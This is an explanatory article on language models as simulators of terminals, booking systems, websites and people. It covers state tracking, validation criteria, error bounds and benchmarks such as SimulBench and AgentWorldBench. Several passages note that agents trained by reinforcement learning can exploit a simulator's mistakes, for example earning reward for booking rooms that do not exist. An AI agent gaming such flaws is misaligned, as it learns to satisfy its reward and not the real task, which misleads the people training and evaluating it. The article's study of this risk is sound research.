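# Using large language models as simulators: what it means and how to test whether they are viable

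## What does it mean for a language model to act as a simulator?

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Much of that text records one thing responding to another, such as a terminal to a command, a shop assistant to a customer, or a game engine to a move. A user can therefore ask the model to play the responder. For example, the user types a Linux command and the model writes what a terminal would print, although no terminal is running. *SimulBench* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains 109 tasks of this kind, developed from prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online. They include simulating an SQL executor, a password generator, a game of tic-tac-toe and a predictor of chemical reactions.

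A language model acts as a simulator when it produces the responses that another system or person (the target) would give, without anyone running that system or asking that person.

Much of the current demand for simulators comes from work on AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions and observing the results, so it needs an environment to act in during training and testing. *False Prophets* (2026), a paper on the security of language-model simulators, lists the usual problems with real environments: they are expensive to set up, slow to reset, and unsafe for an agent to explore when some actions are irreversible. A simulator programmed by hand removes the danger but is still expensive to build. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, put the work at weeks or months for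 a team of experts.

Recruiting people is harder than running software. Jia and colleagues needed someone to converse with the models in their study, and a volunteer would have had to know various programming languages and chess notation. They judged recruiting such volunteers impractical, so they had another language model, GPT-3.5, play the user. Surveys and experiments have the same problem on a larger scale, since recruitment is slow and every participant costs money.

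*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models specifically to simulate terminals, websites, phones and other software, and gives scale and control, rather than cost, as the reason. One of its prompts describes a Linux machine with only 2 GB of free disk space. The prompt specifies that when the agent installs a large package, the download finishes normally but the unpacking fails for lack of space. Arranging that failure on a real machine takes some work, whereas simulating it takes only a paragraph of instructions. It is also a little harder to say what counts as correct output, because nobody has built the machine being simulated.

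### State, action, observation

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OccuBench*, write the definition in one line:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f(sₜ, aₜ; c)

The function f is the language model. The state, sₜ, is everything about the target at step t that affects what happens next, including anything hidden from view. The action, aₜ, is what the agent or user does. The text that sets up the simulation is c: the rules, the tools an agent may call, the starting state, and notes on what each field of the state means. The simulator uses these to produce a new state, sₜ₊₁, and an observation, oₜ₊₁, which is the part of the response returned to whoever acted. One pass through the function is a transition. A rollout is a sequence of many transitions in which the simulator's earlier outputs become part of its input.

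The example of a small hotel shows why the definition separates the state from the observation. The hotel has two free rooms, 101 and 102. Its booking system stores each room's status, a count of free rooms and a log of bookings. An agent books room 101 for a guest named Okafor.

| | Before | After a correct transition | After a faulty transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 101 | free | booked | booked |
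| Room 102 | free | free | free |
| Free-room count | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Booking log | empty | 101, Okafor | 101, Okafor |
| Observation | | "Booking confirmed" | "Booking confirmed" |

The agent receives the same two correct words in both cases. On its next turn it looks up the breakfast hours, and then it adds a note about Okafor's late arrival. The simulator handles both requests correctly. Then a family asks for two rooms. The agent checks availability, three turns after the booking, and the simulator returns two free rooms when the real hotel has only one, so the agent promises the family both.

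The error happened at the booking, but it first shows in the transcript at the availability check, as a false number. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulators of this kind, therefore scores the returned text and the resulting state separately, because a match on one does not guarantee a match on the other. A simulator may also update all three parts of the hotel's record correctly but return the confirmation in a format the real system never uses.

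The harm depends on what the simulator is for. If it is used to train an agent, the agent may earn a reward for selling a room that does not exist. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) warn in *GlobeBench*, another benchmark, that when an agent can exploit a simulator's mistakes, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fits the agent to those mistakes instead of to the real system.

Prompt writers try to prevent this problem with instructions in the prompt. For example, Hu and colleagues attach a note to a state field that the remaining inventory "decreases after each booking". A real booking system runs code that subtracts one every time, but a language model has to apply the instruction again at each step, and nothing forces it to.

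Some changes are even harder to track because they aren't specified in any action. Wang and colleagues, who simulate text games, split each transition into two parts. In their example, a player turns on a sink, which is the *action-driven* change. A cup in the sink then fills with water, which is *environment-driven* because it follows from how the game's world works. In the hotel, a provisional hold that lapses at six o'clock while nobody touches the system would also be environment-driven. Their simulator must also return a score and indicate whether the game is over, so the exact outputs vary with the target, but the core of the function stays the same.

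### What the target can be

Jia and colleagues divide targets into human and non-human ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes nearly the same distinction, between the external environment and the human user. It helps to divide the non-human targets further into single tools and whole environments, because their demands on memory differ so much.

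The hotel has an example of each. The tool is its price calculator, which takes a room rate and a number of nights and returns a total. The environment is its booking system, which has a record that persists and changes. The person is a caller who wants a room for Friday, and the group is last year's guests answering a satisfaction survey.

A request to the calculator has one right answer and contains everything needed to find it. A request to the booking system also has a right answer, but that answer depends on what has happened since the morning. The caller has a state too, which the survey describes as preferences, intentions and progress on the task as they evolve over a dialogue. But nobody can look that state up, and no single next sentence is the correct one, since the same caller might phrase the request differently an hour later. A simulator of the group has to get a distribution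 right. If a third of real guests would complain about noise, a simulator that has every guest mention noise politely is wrong about the group, even if each reply could pass for a real guest's.

The calculator and the booking system also illustrate the usual distinction between *stateless* and *stateful* targets. Jia and colleagues define a stateless task as a one-time call that takes a request and returns an output according to some rule. Their example is password generation. A stateful task has an underlying environment that changes with each request, as in a Linux terminal or a game of tic-tac-toe.

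The literature does not use these terms quite consistently. *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls web search stateless but adds that its state is carried implicitly in the conversation history. This makes sense for a simulated search engine. A search does not change the web, but if a simulator invents a page in answer to one query, it should return the same page when the agent repeats the query. A real search engine can retrieve the existing page, while the simulator has to rely on its own earlier output. Simulating a stateless target can therefore require keeping state.

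### Whether the simulator is shown the state

The definition takes sₜ as an input but does not specify where it comes from. Researchers have used two approaches, and results from one do not carry over to the other.

Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give the model the state. In *EnvSimBench*, the prompt contains the full record before the action, the action, and the source code of the tool that would perform it. The model returns the feedback text and a list of changes. A separate program applies those changes to the record, and the prediction is correct only if the result equals the true state after the action. For the hotel, the model would read that two rooms are free and would have to return three changes: mark room 101 as booked, reduce the count of free rooms to one, and add a line to the log. Every test case starts from a true record, so a mistake in one case cannot carry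 over to the next.

This setting is formally called a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that can happen next. Earlier states and actions don't change these probabilities, because the current state already contains all the relevant information about the past.

Saban and colleagues withhold the state. Their simulator receives only the visible turns so far and a final action, and has to predict the response. *Qwen-AgentWorld* works from the same material, plus the text that sets up the simulation:

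predicted oₜ₊₁ = f(c, all observations so far, all actions so far)

No sₜ appears on the right-hand side. This is the partially observable case, or POMDP, and here the simulator does two jobs at once: it works out what the state must be by now, and it works out what the action does to it. Liu and colleagues describe the first job with the notion of a *belief state*, a probability for each state the target might be in, given the history:

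bₜ(s) = Pr(Sₜ = s | hₜ)

where hₜ is the sequence of past actions and observations. Once the transcript shows two free rooms at the start, one confirmed booking and no other traffic, almost all the probability should sit on one free room. If the transcript never gave the starting number, the belief would spread over two rooms, ten or fifty, and no simulator, however good, could name the right count. Saban and colleagues screen their test items for this, and discard those whose answer depends on facts that the history does not show.

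*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, compares language models with world models in general, meaning anything that tracks a state and predicts how it changes. Other world models can store the state as an explicit variable, but a language model re-derives it from the text on every pass. In the partially observable version of the hotel, then, there may be no running count of free rooms anywhere that could be wrong. When the family asks for two rooms, the model has to find the original "2" in the setup text, find the booking, check that nobody cancelled, and subtract. If it just copies the "2", which may be the only place the number occurs, it gives the false answer described earlier.

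A wrong answer can come from either a bad update or a bad reconstruction of the state. Once the simulator has written "two rooms available", that line becomes part of the history it uses to reconstruct the state next time.

Some designs try to get the benefits of showing the model the current state without a real system to supply it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) opens its prompt with "You are the environment" and gives the model a structured record of the session. The model must read this record before it decides what changes, and it then submits the changes and the exact observation together. The count of free rooms is stored in a file, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the transcript. But the record is only as accurate as the changes the model submits, so if the model fails to lower the count, the error stays in the file.

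A more drastic remedy is to have the language model write a booking program and let an ordinary computer run it. Li and colleagues describe the model in this case as no longer the world model but "its author". This is a different use of language models, and it fails in different ways. From here on, "simulator" means a model that produces the responses itself.

### The claim that language models are simulators by nature

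In writing on AI safety, "simulator" also names a theory of what language models are. *Simulators* (janus, 2022), a pseudonymous essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, sets out this theory using GPT-3 as its main example. Earlier theory had mostly imagined advanced AI as an agent with a goal, which fitted GPT-3 badly because the same network would continue a speech for either side of any argument. janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though some of the things that obey them, such as people, do. On this view, the network is a rule for continuing text, and the characters and machines in the text are *simulacra*, which develop according to that rule. To generate text, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, a program draws one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a rollout,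 or simulated run, of whatever process the text seems to describe.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) took up the idea, partly to discourage people from crediting chatbots with beliefs and intentions. It describes a chatbot as playing a role, more like an improviser than an actor who has studied the part. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of a particular object and answers questions about it, whereas a language model, by default, doesn't settle on an object and produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. To test this, a user can ask the model to name the object at the end of the game, then have it generate that reply again. The new reply will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer.

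In a practical simulation, a model that plays the hotel's caller may have no budget until the agent asks about money, and a second run from the same point may produce a different one. Shanahan and colleagues note that this defect is easy to fix, for instance by having the model write down its object in a monologue the player does not see. The session record in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* does much the same for an environment.

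The simulator theory gives less reason to expect accuracy than its name suggests. It gives a reason to expect that a model shown a booking transcript will continue it in the manner of a booking system. But training pushes the model to match its training text, and "Booking confirmed" is a likely continuation whether one room remains or forty, so a model can be very good at producing likely text and poor at tracking the number of rooms. janus acknowledges that a predictor that has inferred the wrong laws can still run simulations, which will "systematically diverge from reality", and that most texts leave out much of what determined how they went on. The claim that rollouts become indistinguishable from the training data describes a limit that training approaches, not the measured performance of any model.

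Another objection is that predicting a text is a different task from re-running the process that wrote it, and sometimes a much harder one. In a comment under *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka calls its core thesis wrong and quotes an example about prime numbers. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives a product and then its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah defends a weaker reading, in which we can guess what a model will write by asking what real process most likely produced the text so far and what that process would write next. Shah grants that this is literally false, again because of factoring, but considers it a good first approximation. That seems about right, though the model may identify the right process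 and still be unable to compute what it would do.

Shah's rule of thumb also concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text. The assistants that most people use have been trained further. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the theory to these assistants. It proposes that the first phase of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that the later phase, post-training, refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, where the three work, is unsure how complete this account is and whether it will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

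Marks and colleagues point out that a model can try to simulate something without being able to. They discuss models with advanced mathematical skills that nonetheless state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscount the letters in a word. In their interpretation, the model is still trying to play a competent assistant but lacks the ability. A model simulating a booking system could likewise fail to keep count of two rooms.

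## What would show that a simulator is good enough?

People who simulate weather, weapons and engineering projects had to answer this question long before language models existed. They distinguish verification, which checks that the program does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks the model against the thing it represents. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) defines validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended application, over the conditions it has to cover.

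A simulator is valid for a particular purpose, and calling it valid in general means very little. Sargent says people should validate a simulator for each question they want it to answer, and that it may pass under one set of conditions and fail under another. For example, a simulated booking system that quotes every price correctly but miscounts the available rooms could be used to test whether an agent can compare prices, but not whether the agent overbooks.

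The purpose also determines how much accuracy is enough. Sargent recommends setting the acceptable range of error before or very early in development, but concedes that researchers have paid little attention to working out the minimum accuracy needed. *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) reports the philosopher Wendy Parker's argument that a detailed numerical prediction may need stricter standards than a claim about how a class of systems tends to behave.

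The older practice doesn't fully apply to language models. In part of Sargent's procedure, experts review the theory behind the simulation and programmers check its code. This works because the target's causes and rules are written into such simulations. A language model is closer to a regression, which comes purely from data. That leaves what Sargent calls operational validation, which compares the simulator's output with the target's. Sargent thinks a high degree of confidence is usually impossible when nobody can observe the target. This makes it harder to validate simulators of invented systems, such as the Linux machine with a nearly full disk in *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

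A single failure under one set of conditions makes a model invalid for its purpose, but a model may still fail under other conditions however many tests it has passed. Parker therefore asks for severe tests, which a simulator would probably fail if it were wrong, and complains that much evaluation consists of putting simulated and real output side by side. By this standard, the hotel's "Booking confirmed" is weak evidence, and asking afterwards how many rooms are free is a better test.

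### Nine criteria

| Criterion | A test that a poor simulator would fail |
|---|---|
| Correct single steps | Supply a true history and one action, then compare the reply and the new state with the real ones |
| Agreement with earlier history | Change a setting, do other things for several turns, then ask for the setting |
| Refusing forbidden actions and accepting allowed ones | Try to book an occupied room, then a free one |
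| The target's real format | Feed the output to the software that normally reads the target's output |
| Stability over rollouts | Let an agent finish a task in the simulator, then replay its actions on the real system |
| Right response to a changed input | Run the same history with two free rooms and then with seven, and check which answers change |
| Right spread of answers | Draw many replies and compare their proportions with those of real people or systems |
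| Robustness to rewording | Put the same request in different words and check that the answer stays the same |
| Utility | Use the simulator for its purpose, and measure on the real target whether this helped |

Even the simplest of these tests requires deciding what counts as correct. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores single steps by exact match, so the model must reproduce the next observation and reward exactly, given the real history up to that point. For TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the paper treats the score as a lower bound because several descriptions can fit the same situation. Exact match is too strict there, but it may be about right for a terminal whose output another program will read.

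A test of refusals should include both invalid and valid actions, because a simulator that rejects everything or accepts everything would pass a test with only one kind. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on what users leave unsaid, uses a language model as the environment. It instructs the model to check that the action exists for the object and that its preconditions hold, then work out the result, update the state and return the response that the scenario specifies. If an agent has set a phone to Do Not Disturb, later queries must show it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* similarly instructs its simulator to reproduce the real environment's errors and failures, in the exact format that environment uses and with no commentary. Instructions like these state the criteria well, but evaluators still have to test whether the model follows them.

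Changing an input should change some of a simulator's answers, but rewording it should change none, so the two tests catch opposite mistakes. A simulator that mostly reacts to surface wording can fail both. It can repeat a familiar room count after the count has changed, and give a new answer when only the phrasing has changed. Sargent recommends the first kind of test, called sensitivity analysis, especially where real data are scarce. An expert can often say which way an output should move without knowing the exact figure.

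When a target's output varies at random, Sargent compares statistics such as its mean and variance with the simulator's. Matching the mean alone is not enough. If half of a hotel's guests rate it 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, a simulator in which every guest answers 3 has the right mean but gets every rating wrong. If the target is a price calculator, which always gives the same output for the same input, any variation between the simulator's runs on that input is an error.

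Li, Wang and colleagues sort such criteria into three levels. The first, *fidelity and consistency*, covers whether single steps are accurate and whether a rollout stays coherent. The second, *scalability and robustness*, covers how accuracy grows with training data and model size, and whether it holds up with unfamiliar rooms and agents. The third, *agent utility*, is whether a faithful simulator makes an agent better at its task. They test this by letting an agent try an irreversible purchase in simulation first, by training agents on simulated runs, and by teaching a model how an environment behaves before reinforcement learning begins.

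The framework is useful because it calls for measuring utility directly instead of inferring it from fidelity. It fits other uses less well. Scalability concerns how to build simulators, so it is mostly irrelevant to someone deciding whether to trust a finished one. Because the framework is about environments for agents, it has no separate category for the spread of answers in a human population. In a later survey, Li and colleagues add another level, whether the simulator preserves an agent's behaviour, and conclude that any single metric overstates competence somewhere.

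### How errors add up

Suppose a simulator gets each step wrong with probability e, and errors at different steps are independent. One step is right with probability 1 − e, two in a row with probability (1 − e)², and so on:

Pr(no error in T steps) = (1 − e)ᵀ

A simulator that is 99% accurate per step completes about 61% of 50-step runs without an error. At 95% accuracy, it completes only about 8% without one. For 90% of runs to be error-free, it needs about 99.8% accuracy per step, which is hard to reach for anything that writes its answers word by word.

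This formula counts spoiled runs without measuring how much the errors matter. A result from reinforcement learning, the *simulation lemma*, addresses that. It compares the value of a policy in the real environment with its value in the simulator. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002, and state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

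|V − V̂| ≤ εᵣ / (1 − γ) + γεₜ / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's real value and V̂ is its value in the simulator, so the left side is the error in judging how well an agent does. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose weight over time. 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective number of steps, which is 50 when γ = 0.98.

The error in the expected reward is at most εᵣ at any step, and εᵣ is divided by 1 − γ because the same error can recur at every step. The transition error, εₜ, is found by adding up, for each state, the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. The total is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one that never gets the next state right, and εₜ is the largest total for any state. If the target has one correct next state and the simulator misses it with probability e, the total is 2e. The denominator includes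 a 2 because εₜ/2 is the share of probability in the wrong place.

The transition term has (1 − γ)² because the simulator can produce a wrong state at many steps, and after each error the agent may collect the wrong reward for many more steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that transition errors are much more serious than reward errors, because the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon.

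For a run of exactly T steps without discounting, the bound becomes εᵣT + εₜT(T − 1)/4. The table shows this bound for 50 steps, assuming the simulator predicts rewards perfectly and the maximum total reward is 50. The last column uses a tighter bound that Lobel and Parr derive.

| Wrong next state, per step | Runs without error | Largest error in value, original lemma | Largest error in value, Lobel and Parr |
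|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 61% | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 8% | 61.3 | 31.5 |

At 5%, the original lemma allows an error of 61 points on a scale that ends at 50, so it gives no information. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap after t steps, and show that the overlap is at least (1 − εₜ/2)ᵗ, which is the first formula with εₜ/2 in place of e.

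They also prove that their bound is tight by constructing a case that reaches it. In that case, the real system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. At each step, the simulator has a small chance of moving to a state that gives no reward, which it never leaves.

An agent trained in the simulator can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound. The simulator's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one that training selects, and the two errors add up. With a 1% error per step, the agent could score 21 points below the best possible result on a 50-point scale.

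### When these calculations mislead

The first formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across runs. But a simulator might be wrong on 1% of steps because it mishandles one type of request. If that request comes up in 2% of runs and makes half of the steps in those runs wrong, 98% of runs have no errors, while the formula gives 61%. The same simulator would be useless for an agent that handles only such requests, because it would get about half of the steps wrong.

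Errors also stop being independent once the simulator builds on its own mistakes. Tests that supply a true history at every step can't detect this, because they only measure how often the simulator makes its first mistake.

Many errors are harmless. For example, a room description in different words fails an exact match but doesn't affect the agent. In TextWorld, a model that Li, Wang and colleagues trained matched the real output on only 71% of steps, yet action sequences that agents produced in the simulator succeeded in the real game 92% as often as sequences they produced in the real game. If errors were independent and all of them mattered, that error rate would have ruined nearly every long run.

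Some errors are also temporary. A simulator that recounts the bookings each time may give the wrong number of free rooms once and the right number on the next query, provided it doesn't copy its earlier mistake. In the case that makes Lobel and Parr's bound tight, by contrast, the simulator can't recover from an error.

The lemma is also hard to apply because it requires the largest error over all states, and nobody can check every state of a system whose states are pages of text. A benchmark measures only the average error over the states collected for it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that uses this average and adds a term for how much the evaluated agent's behavior differs from that of the agent that collected the data. So high accuracy on a careful agent's logs is weaker evidence that the simulator will be accurate for a clumsy agent,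 or for the same agent after more training.

The calculations are best read as a warning about long runs. They can't replace running the simulator for 50 steps and checking the result.

### Errors that do not affect the decision

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the tightness of these bounds as a reason to stop refining the analysis and change what simulators learn to get right. The main idea here is older. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model only has to be correct about what its user will compute with it. For an agent that plans by estimating values, the basic computation is the Bellman update:

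(Bv)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γv(S′) ]

Here s is the current state, A is the action the policy chooses, r is the reward and S′ is the next state. The function v gives every state a score. The update is the expected value of the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of scoring functions, if they produce the same update in every state for every pairing of a policy with a scoring function.

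This formula uses only the next state's score, so a simulator can get the state wrong without affecting the result if the score is the same. Suppose the simulated hotel puts a guest in room 102 when the real one would use 101. If the score depends only on how many rooms are left, the agent will still rank "accept the booking" and "decline it" correctly. The error matters if the score also depends on which rooms are left, for example because another guest needs 101 to avoid stairs.

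Adding policies or scoring functions leaves fewer acceptable models, until only a perfect one remains. This is a mathematical version of Sargent's point about purposes, since a simulator that must serve more purposes has to be right about more things.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) set a weaker requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence*, where the model only has to give the correct value of each policy. It can be wrong about any feature that doesn't affect those values. They prove that if a model is right about the value of every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), the best policy in the model is also best in the real environment. Ranking policies requires even less, since a simulator that overrated all of them by the same amount would still pick the best one.

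This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Grimm and colleagues show that the model under which the observed data are most likely may not be value equivalent, even when the available models include one that is. Language models learn by making their training text likely, so they may still get details that matter wrong. The guarantee also depends on which policies are on the list. If the list leaves out the only optimal policy, the simulator may underestimate its value and the agent may never choose it. An agent in training is likely to try policies nobody listed, which is how it finds the exploitable mistakes that *GlobeBench* warns about.

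*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. It calls a simulator functionally consistent with the real environment if an agent would choose each action with the same probability after seeing the simulated observation as after seeing the real one. Functional consistency concerns the agent's choices, while value equivalence concerns their worth, but both ignore differences between the simulator and the environment that have no consequences.

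Their test uses WebShop, an artificial online shop for agents. They damaged result pages in two ways, by deleting irrelevant products or by deleting the product the agent was about to select. A sensible measure should give a lower score to the page missing the product the agent needed. Word overlap gave that page 0.96 and the page missing irrelevant products 0.80. GPT-4o, judging the pages' content, gave them 0.82 and 0.47. Both measures gave the higher score to the wrong page, because deleting one product leaves most of the text intact.

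Huang and colleagues' own measure gave scores of 0.10 and 0.76. It takes the next action from a real recording and compares how likely a fixed reference agent is to take that action after each version of the page. A gap in either direction lowers the score, so making the right action too obvious also reduces it. The measure uses only one recorded action and one reference agent, and a different agent might respond to a product that this one ignored.

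### What each use requires

For *training* agents, utility is the deciding criterion. When the real system is available, utility is fairly easy to test by training one agent with the simulator and one without, and comparing them on the real task. A simulator can be wrong about many single steps and still pass this test. It is especially important that the simulator refuse forbidden actions, because an agent that is rewarded for them will learn to take them. The format of its output should also match the real system's, because an agent can come to rely on output that the real system never produces. Finally, the simulator has to be robust to odd behaviour, which is common in agents early in training.

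*Testing* agents leaves less room for simulator error. If the simulator replaces the real test, no later check will reveal its mistakes. An error that helps two agents equally can leave their ranking intact but would invalidate a claim that one of them succeeds 90% of the time. The simulator has to stay stable for as long as the longest task in the test. A simulator that is too easy will overstate every agent's ability, and the survey by Li and colleagues describes simulated users who do this by being too cooperative. If the test is for rare, serious failures, average accuracy is almost irrelevant, because a single wrongly accepted action may be the event the test was meant to count.

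For *studying people*, what matters is the spread of answers and how they change when an input changes, because an experiment changes one thing to see what happens. Whether a single reply is correct mostly doesn't matter. Robustness to rewording matters more than in other uses, because if swapping a word for a synonym shifts the answer, the study may be measuring the prompt. How strict to be depends on the claim, as Parker suggests. An estimate that 34% of guests would pay for breakfast requires the right proportions, while a claim that fewer would pay at a higher price requires only the right direction, which a simulator could get from common sense without any information about these particular guests.

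## How can open-ended simulations be scored across many kinds of task?

A program can check a simulated price calculator, because each request has one right answer. It is much harder to write a program that grades a text adventure, a web page and a chess opponent. Benchmarks that cover many kinds of target therefore tend to use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

SimulBench (Jia et al., 2024), an early attempt, proposed the mean grade over many varied tasks as an indicator of whether language models are viable as simulators. The models it tested are long out of date, but later benchmarks have faced the same design problems.

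### SimulBench's frozen dialogues

SimulBench took 59 of its 109 tasks from a public collection of ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4 wrote the other 50, which Jia and colleagues checked by hand. GPT-3.5 played the user, with instructions to complain about errors, move on to the next step, or ask for something rarer or harder. Each dialogue ran for at most four turns.

Jia and colleagues compared models by letting each one talk to this simulated user and grading the results, but found this unfair because the user's requests depend on the replies it gets. By the fourth turn of the password task, the user had asked GPT-4 for a password of 11 characters, LLaMA-2-70B for 16 and Mixtral-8x7B for 28. Averaging over many dialogues would take more computation, and it wouldn't help if the simulated user consistently made harder requests of some models.

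Jia and colleagues gave every model the same dialogue history and final request, and had it write only the next reply. To make these test scripts, they had GPT-3.5 play both the user and the simulator, three times per task, and cut the dialogues off just before a reply. This produced 500 scripts. In 225 of them, the final request is the last one in its dialogue. The other 275 form the hard subset, which the researchers selected by using GPT-4 to find the first request so difficult that GPT-3.5 had answered it wrongly. These scripts stop either at that request or at a later turn.

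Freezing the history makes the comparison fair, but each model then continues from a history that contains GPT-3.5's mistakes rather than its own.

GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest average, 8.74, and GPT-4o scored 8.59. On the scripts that stop at the first difficult request, the five best models scored higher on stateful tasks than on stateless ones (8.75 against 8.45 for GPT-4-Turbo), while most of the weaker models scored higher on stateless tasks. Jia and colleagues conclude that strong models make better use of the history. That may be true, but the stateful and stateless tasks also differ greatly in content. The hardest stateless tasks included ciphers and image code, where one wrong character spoils the answer. Such differences alone could explain a gap of 0.3 points between 38 scripts of one kind and 55 of the other.

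Another result concerns histories that contain errors. GPT-4o averaged 9.40 on the 225 ordinary scripts and 7.57 on the 182 that continue past the first difficult request, where GPT-3.5's wrong answers may be part of the history. The bad history can't explain the whole drop, because the requests are harder too. On the scripts that stop at the first difficult request, GPT-4o had already fallen to 8.65. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is more informative, since both models faced the same scripts:

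| | Ordinary last turn | First difficult request | Later turns, history may contain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.29 | 8.62 | 8.13 |
| GPT-4o | 9.40 | 8.65 | 7.57 |

The two models scored equally well until the history could contain errors, at which point GPT-4o's score fell about twice as much as the other model's. Earlier mistakes seem to have affected GPT-4o more, which is a weakness in a simulator that has to build on its own output.

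SimulBench's main weakness is its lack of reference outputs. GPT-4 saw the dialogue and the reply, but not what a real terminal or a working cipher program would have returned, so it had to work out the right answer itself. It was also instructed to consider helpfulness, depth and creativity, although creativity is undesirable in a simulated terminal. A human annotator checked 100 of its verdicts and found 83 reasonable. Most of the other 17 were too generous.

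On GPT-4's grading scale, a score of 5 or higher means that the reply has no content errors, and 7 or higher means that its format is also right. On this scale, GPT-4-Turbo's average of 8.74 would mean that its typical reply had neither kind of error. But Jia and colleagues report that all the models could explain the rules of a board game but failed to run one properly, sometimes setting up the wrong board. Models scored best on free-form tasks such as generating startup ideas, perhaps partly because it is hard to mark a startup idea wrong. SimulBench scores can rank models by how highly GPT-4 rates their simulations, but they don't measure how often the simulations are right.

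### AgentWorldBench: grading against a real response

The Qwen Team released AgentWorldBench with *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026, and it provides the missing references. The team ran five models as agents on nine existing benchmarks, in real environments, and recorded what the environments returned. The benchmark has 2,170 samples in seven domains: tool calls through MCP (a standard way of connecting models to software), web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. For the last three, the simulator reads and writes a text description of the screen.

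Each sample contains the true history up to some turn and the agent's next action, and the simulator predicts the response. As in SimulBench, the simulator never has to continue from its own output. For the text domains, the team took the first turn, the last turn and three random turns in between from each recording, then kept a random half of all the samples. The first turn tests the simulator with no history, and the last tests it with the longest history available.

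The judge is GPT-5.2. It sees the real response next to the predicted one and gives five grades from 1 to 5:

- *Format*: whether the output has the structure the domain requires, such as valid JSON or the right shell prompt.
- *Factuality*: whether file contents, search results and returned values are correct.
- *Consistency*: whether the output agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- *Realism*: whether it behaves like the real system, including its style and the range of its values.
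- *Quality*: whether anything important is missing, and whether there is padding.

The final score is the average of the five, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

A real response often contains details that no simulator could know, so the team divides content into three types. *Deterministic content* must match exactly. For example, if the agent displays a file it wrote earlier in the session, the simulator must show the file's true contents. *Pre-existing content*, such as the version of a compiler installed before the session began, only has to be plausible and in the right format. The same goes for *runtime metadata* like timestamps and process numbers, so 42731 is just as good as the real process number, 18204.

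This is a fair way to score the simulator, but it limits what a high score means. A simulator can invent the contents of an unseen file, score well for plausibility, and lead an agent to act on facts that are false on the real machine. That matters a great deal if the aim is to predict what will happen on one particular machine, but hardly at all if the aim is to train an agent on many made-up machines.

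### The scores, and what training added

The Qwen Team tested 16 models. The table shows the two with the highest averages, along with Qwen3.5-397B, the general-purpose model that the team compares with its larger simulator to measure the effect of training.

| Domain | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | 68.31 | 68.24 | 70.10 |
| Search | 30.81 | 37.82 | 37.26 |
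| Terminal | 55.30 | 57.73 | 53.69 |
| Software engineering | 64.44 | 68.49 | 66.29 |
| Android | 54.90 | 60.20 | 60.00 |
| Websites | 48.55 | 50.98 | 51.80 |
| Desktop | 60.85 | 67.89 | 68.58 |
| Average | 54.74 | 58.71 | 58.25 |

Every model scored lowest on search, where the best score was 37.82. The simulator can't look at the web, so it has to recall what a search would have found or make something up. The marking is also stricter, because the judge is told to treat the recorded search results as the definitive truth, whereas in terminal simulations it makes an allowance for files nobody has displayed yet. Some of the gap between search and the other domains therefore comes from the marking rules, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

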